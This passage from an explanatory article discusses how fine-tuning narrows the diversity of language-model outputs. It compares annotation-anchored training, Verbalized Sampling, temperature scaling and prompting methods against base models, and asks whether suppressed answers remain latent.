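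In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues varied the examples by fine-tuning 2.5B models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the output followed the variety in the examples, but after annotation-anchored training it depended much less on them. This is the controlled test of training data that the Olmo 3 comparison lacked, and it confirms that imitation can narrow a model without any score. It provides no evidence about whether tags would also protect variety during RLHF or RLVR.

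The main practical drawback is that developers have to plan for the method before pretraining. When the researchers added tags only during SFT, the 1B model's entropy was 7.06, closer to its entropy under ordinary SFT than under the full method.

### Are the missing answers gone or only improbable?

The simplest test is to change only the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws from the list. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking directly. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match its real ones. But the jokes already listed are in the model's context when it generates the next one, which favours a different joke.

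Raising the temperature requires no change to the prompt. If training has turned a ratio of 3 to 1 between two answers into 81 to 1, a temperature of 4 would restore the original ratio if it applied to whole answers. But it applies to each token, and most tokens in a sentence have few sensible alternatives. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 99.9%, and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 50,000 wrong ones. At a temperature of 1.5, the right token's probability falls to 73%, and at 2 it falls to 12%.

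In experiments, raising the temperature soon makes outputs worse. On the persona task, Lanchantin and colleagues found that a higher temperature sharply lowered quality. Springer and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 on stories and found that, beyond a certain point, the ordinary SFT models got worse without becoming more varied. Temperature also can't change which of two next tokens is more likely, so if training has reversed the order of two opening words, no temperature will restore the original order. This may be why a higher temperature didn't close the gap in Yue and colleagues' test.

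Better prompts don't always restore the diversity lost in tuning. Springer and colleagues compared released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters with their base versions. The tuned models wrote more diverse stories when asked to brainstorm first or to write several varied stories in one reply, but the stories were still less diverse than the base models'. Another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, has the model use a random string to vary its choice. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" included 16 different shades with this method, 18 with ordinary sampling from the original Qwen3-8B, and 40 with MoDA.

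These findings are compatible because the studies use different baselines. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an improvement over direct prompting, while Springer and colleagues ask whether a tuned model regains its base model's diversity. If a base model gives five effective answers and tuning reduces them to 1.5, a prompt that raises the number to three doubles the tuned model's diversity but leaves it well below the base model's. The models and diversity measures also differ, so the two studies can't show what share of the loss prompting usually recovers.

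The last row of the annotation table gives more direct evidence that answers can remain in a model that rarely produces them. The 2.5B model has an entropy of 8.30 with tags and 7.01 without them, although its weights are the same. With tags, its answers stayed almost as varied as the base model's, even though its usual answers had narrowed. The recovery of the opposing view after brief recognition training and the long tail of rare rhymes in generated poems are also evidence against complete erasure.

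A suppressed answer that a model can still produce may be hard to find if the user can't describe it in a prompt. Someone tired of reading that time is a river can ask for a metaphor that doesn't involve water, and someone who wants the case for an unplanned holiday can request it. But a mathematician can't describe a proof that nobody has thought of. If training has reduced that proof's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten million, the only way to find it with the same prompt is to draw millions of samples and check them all.
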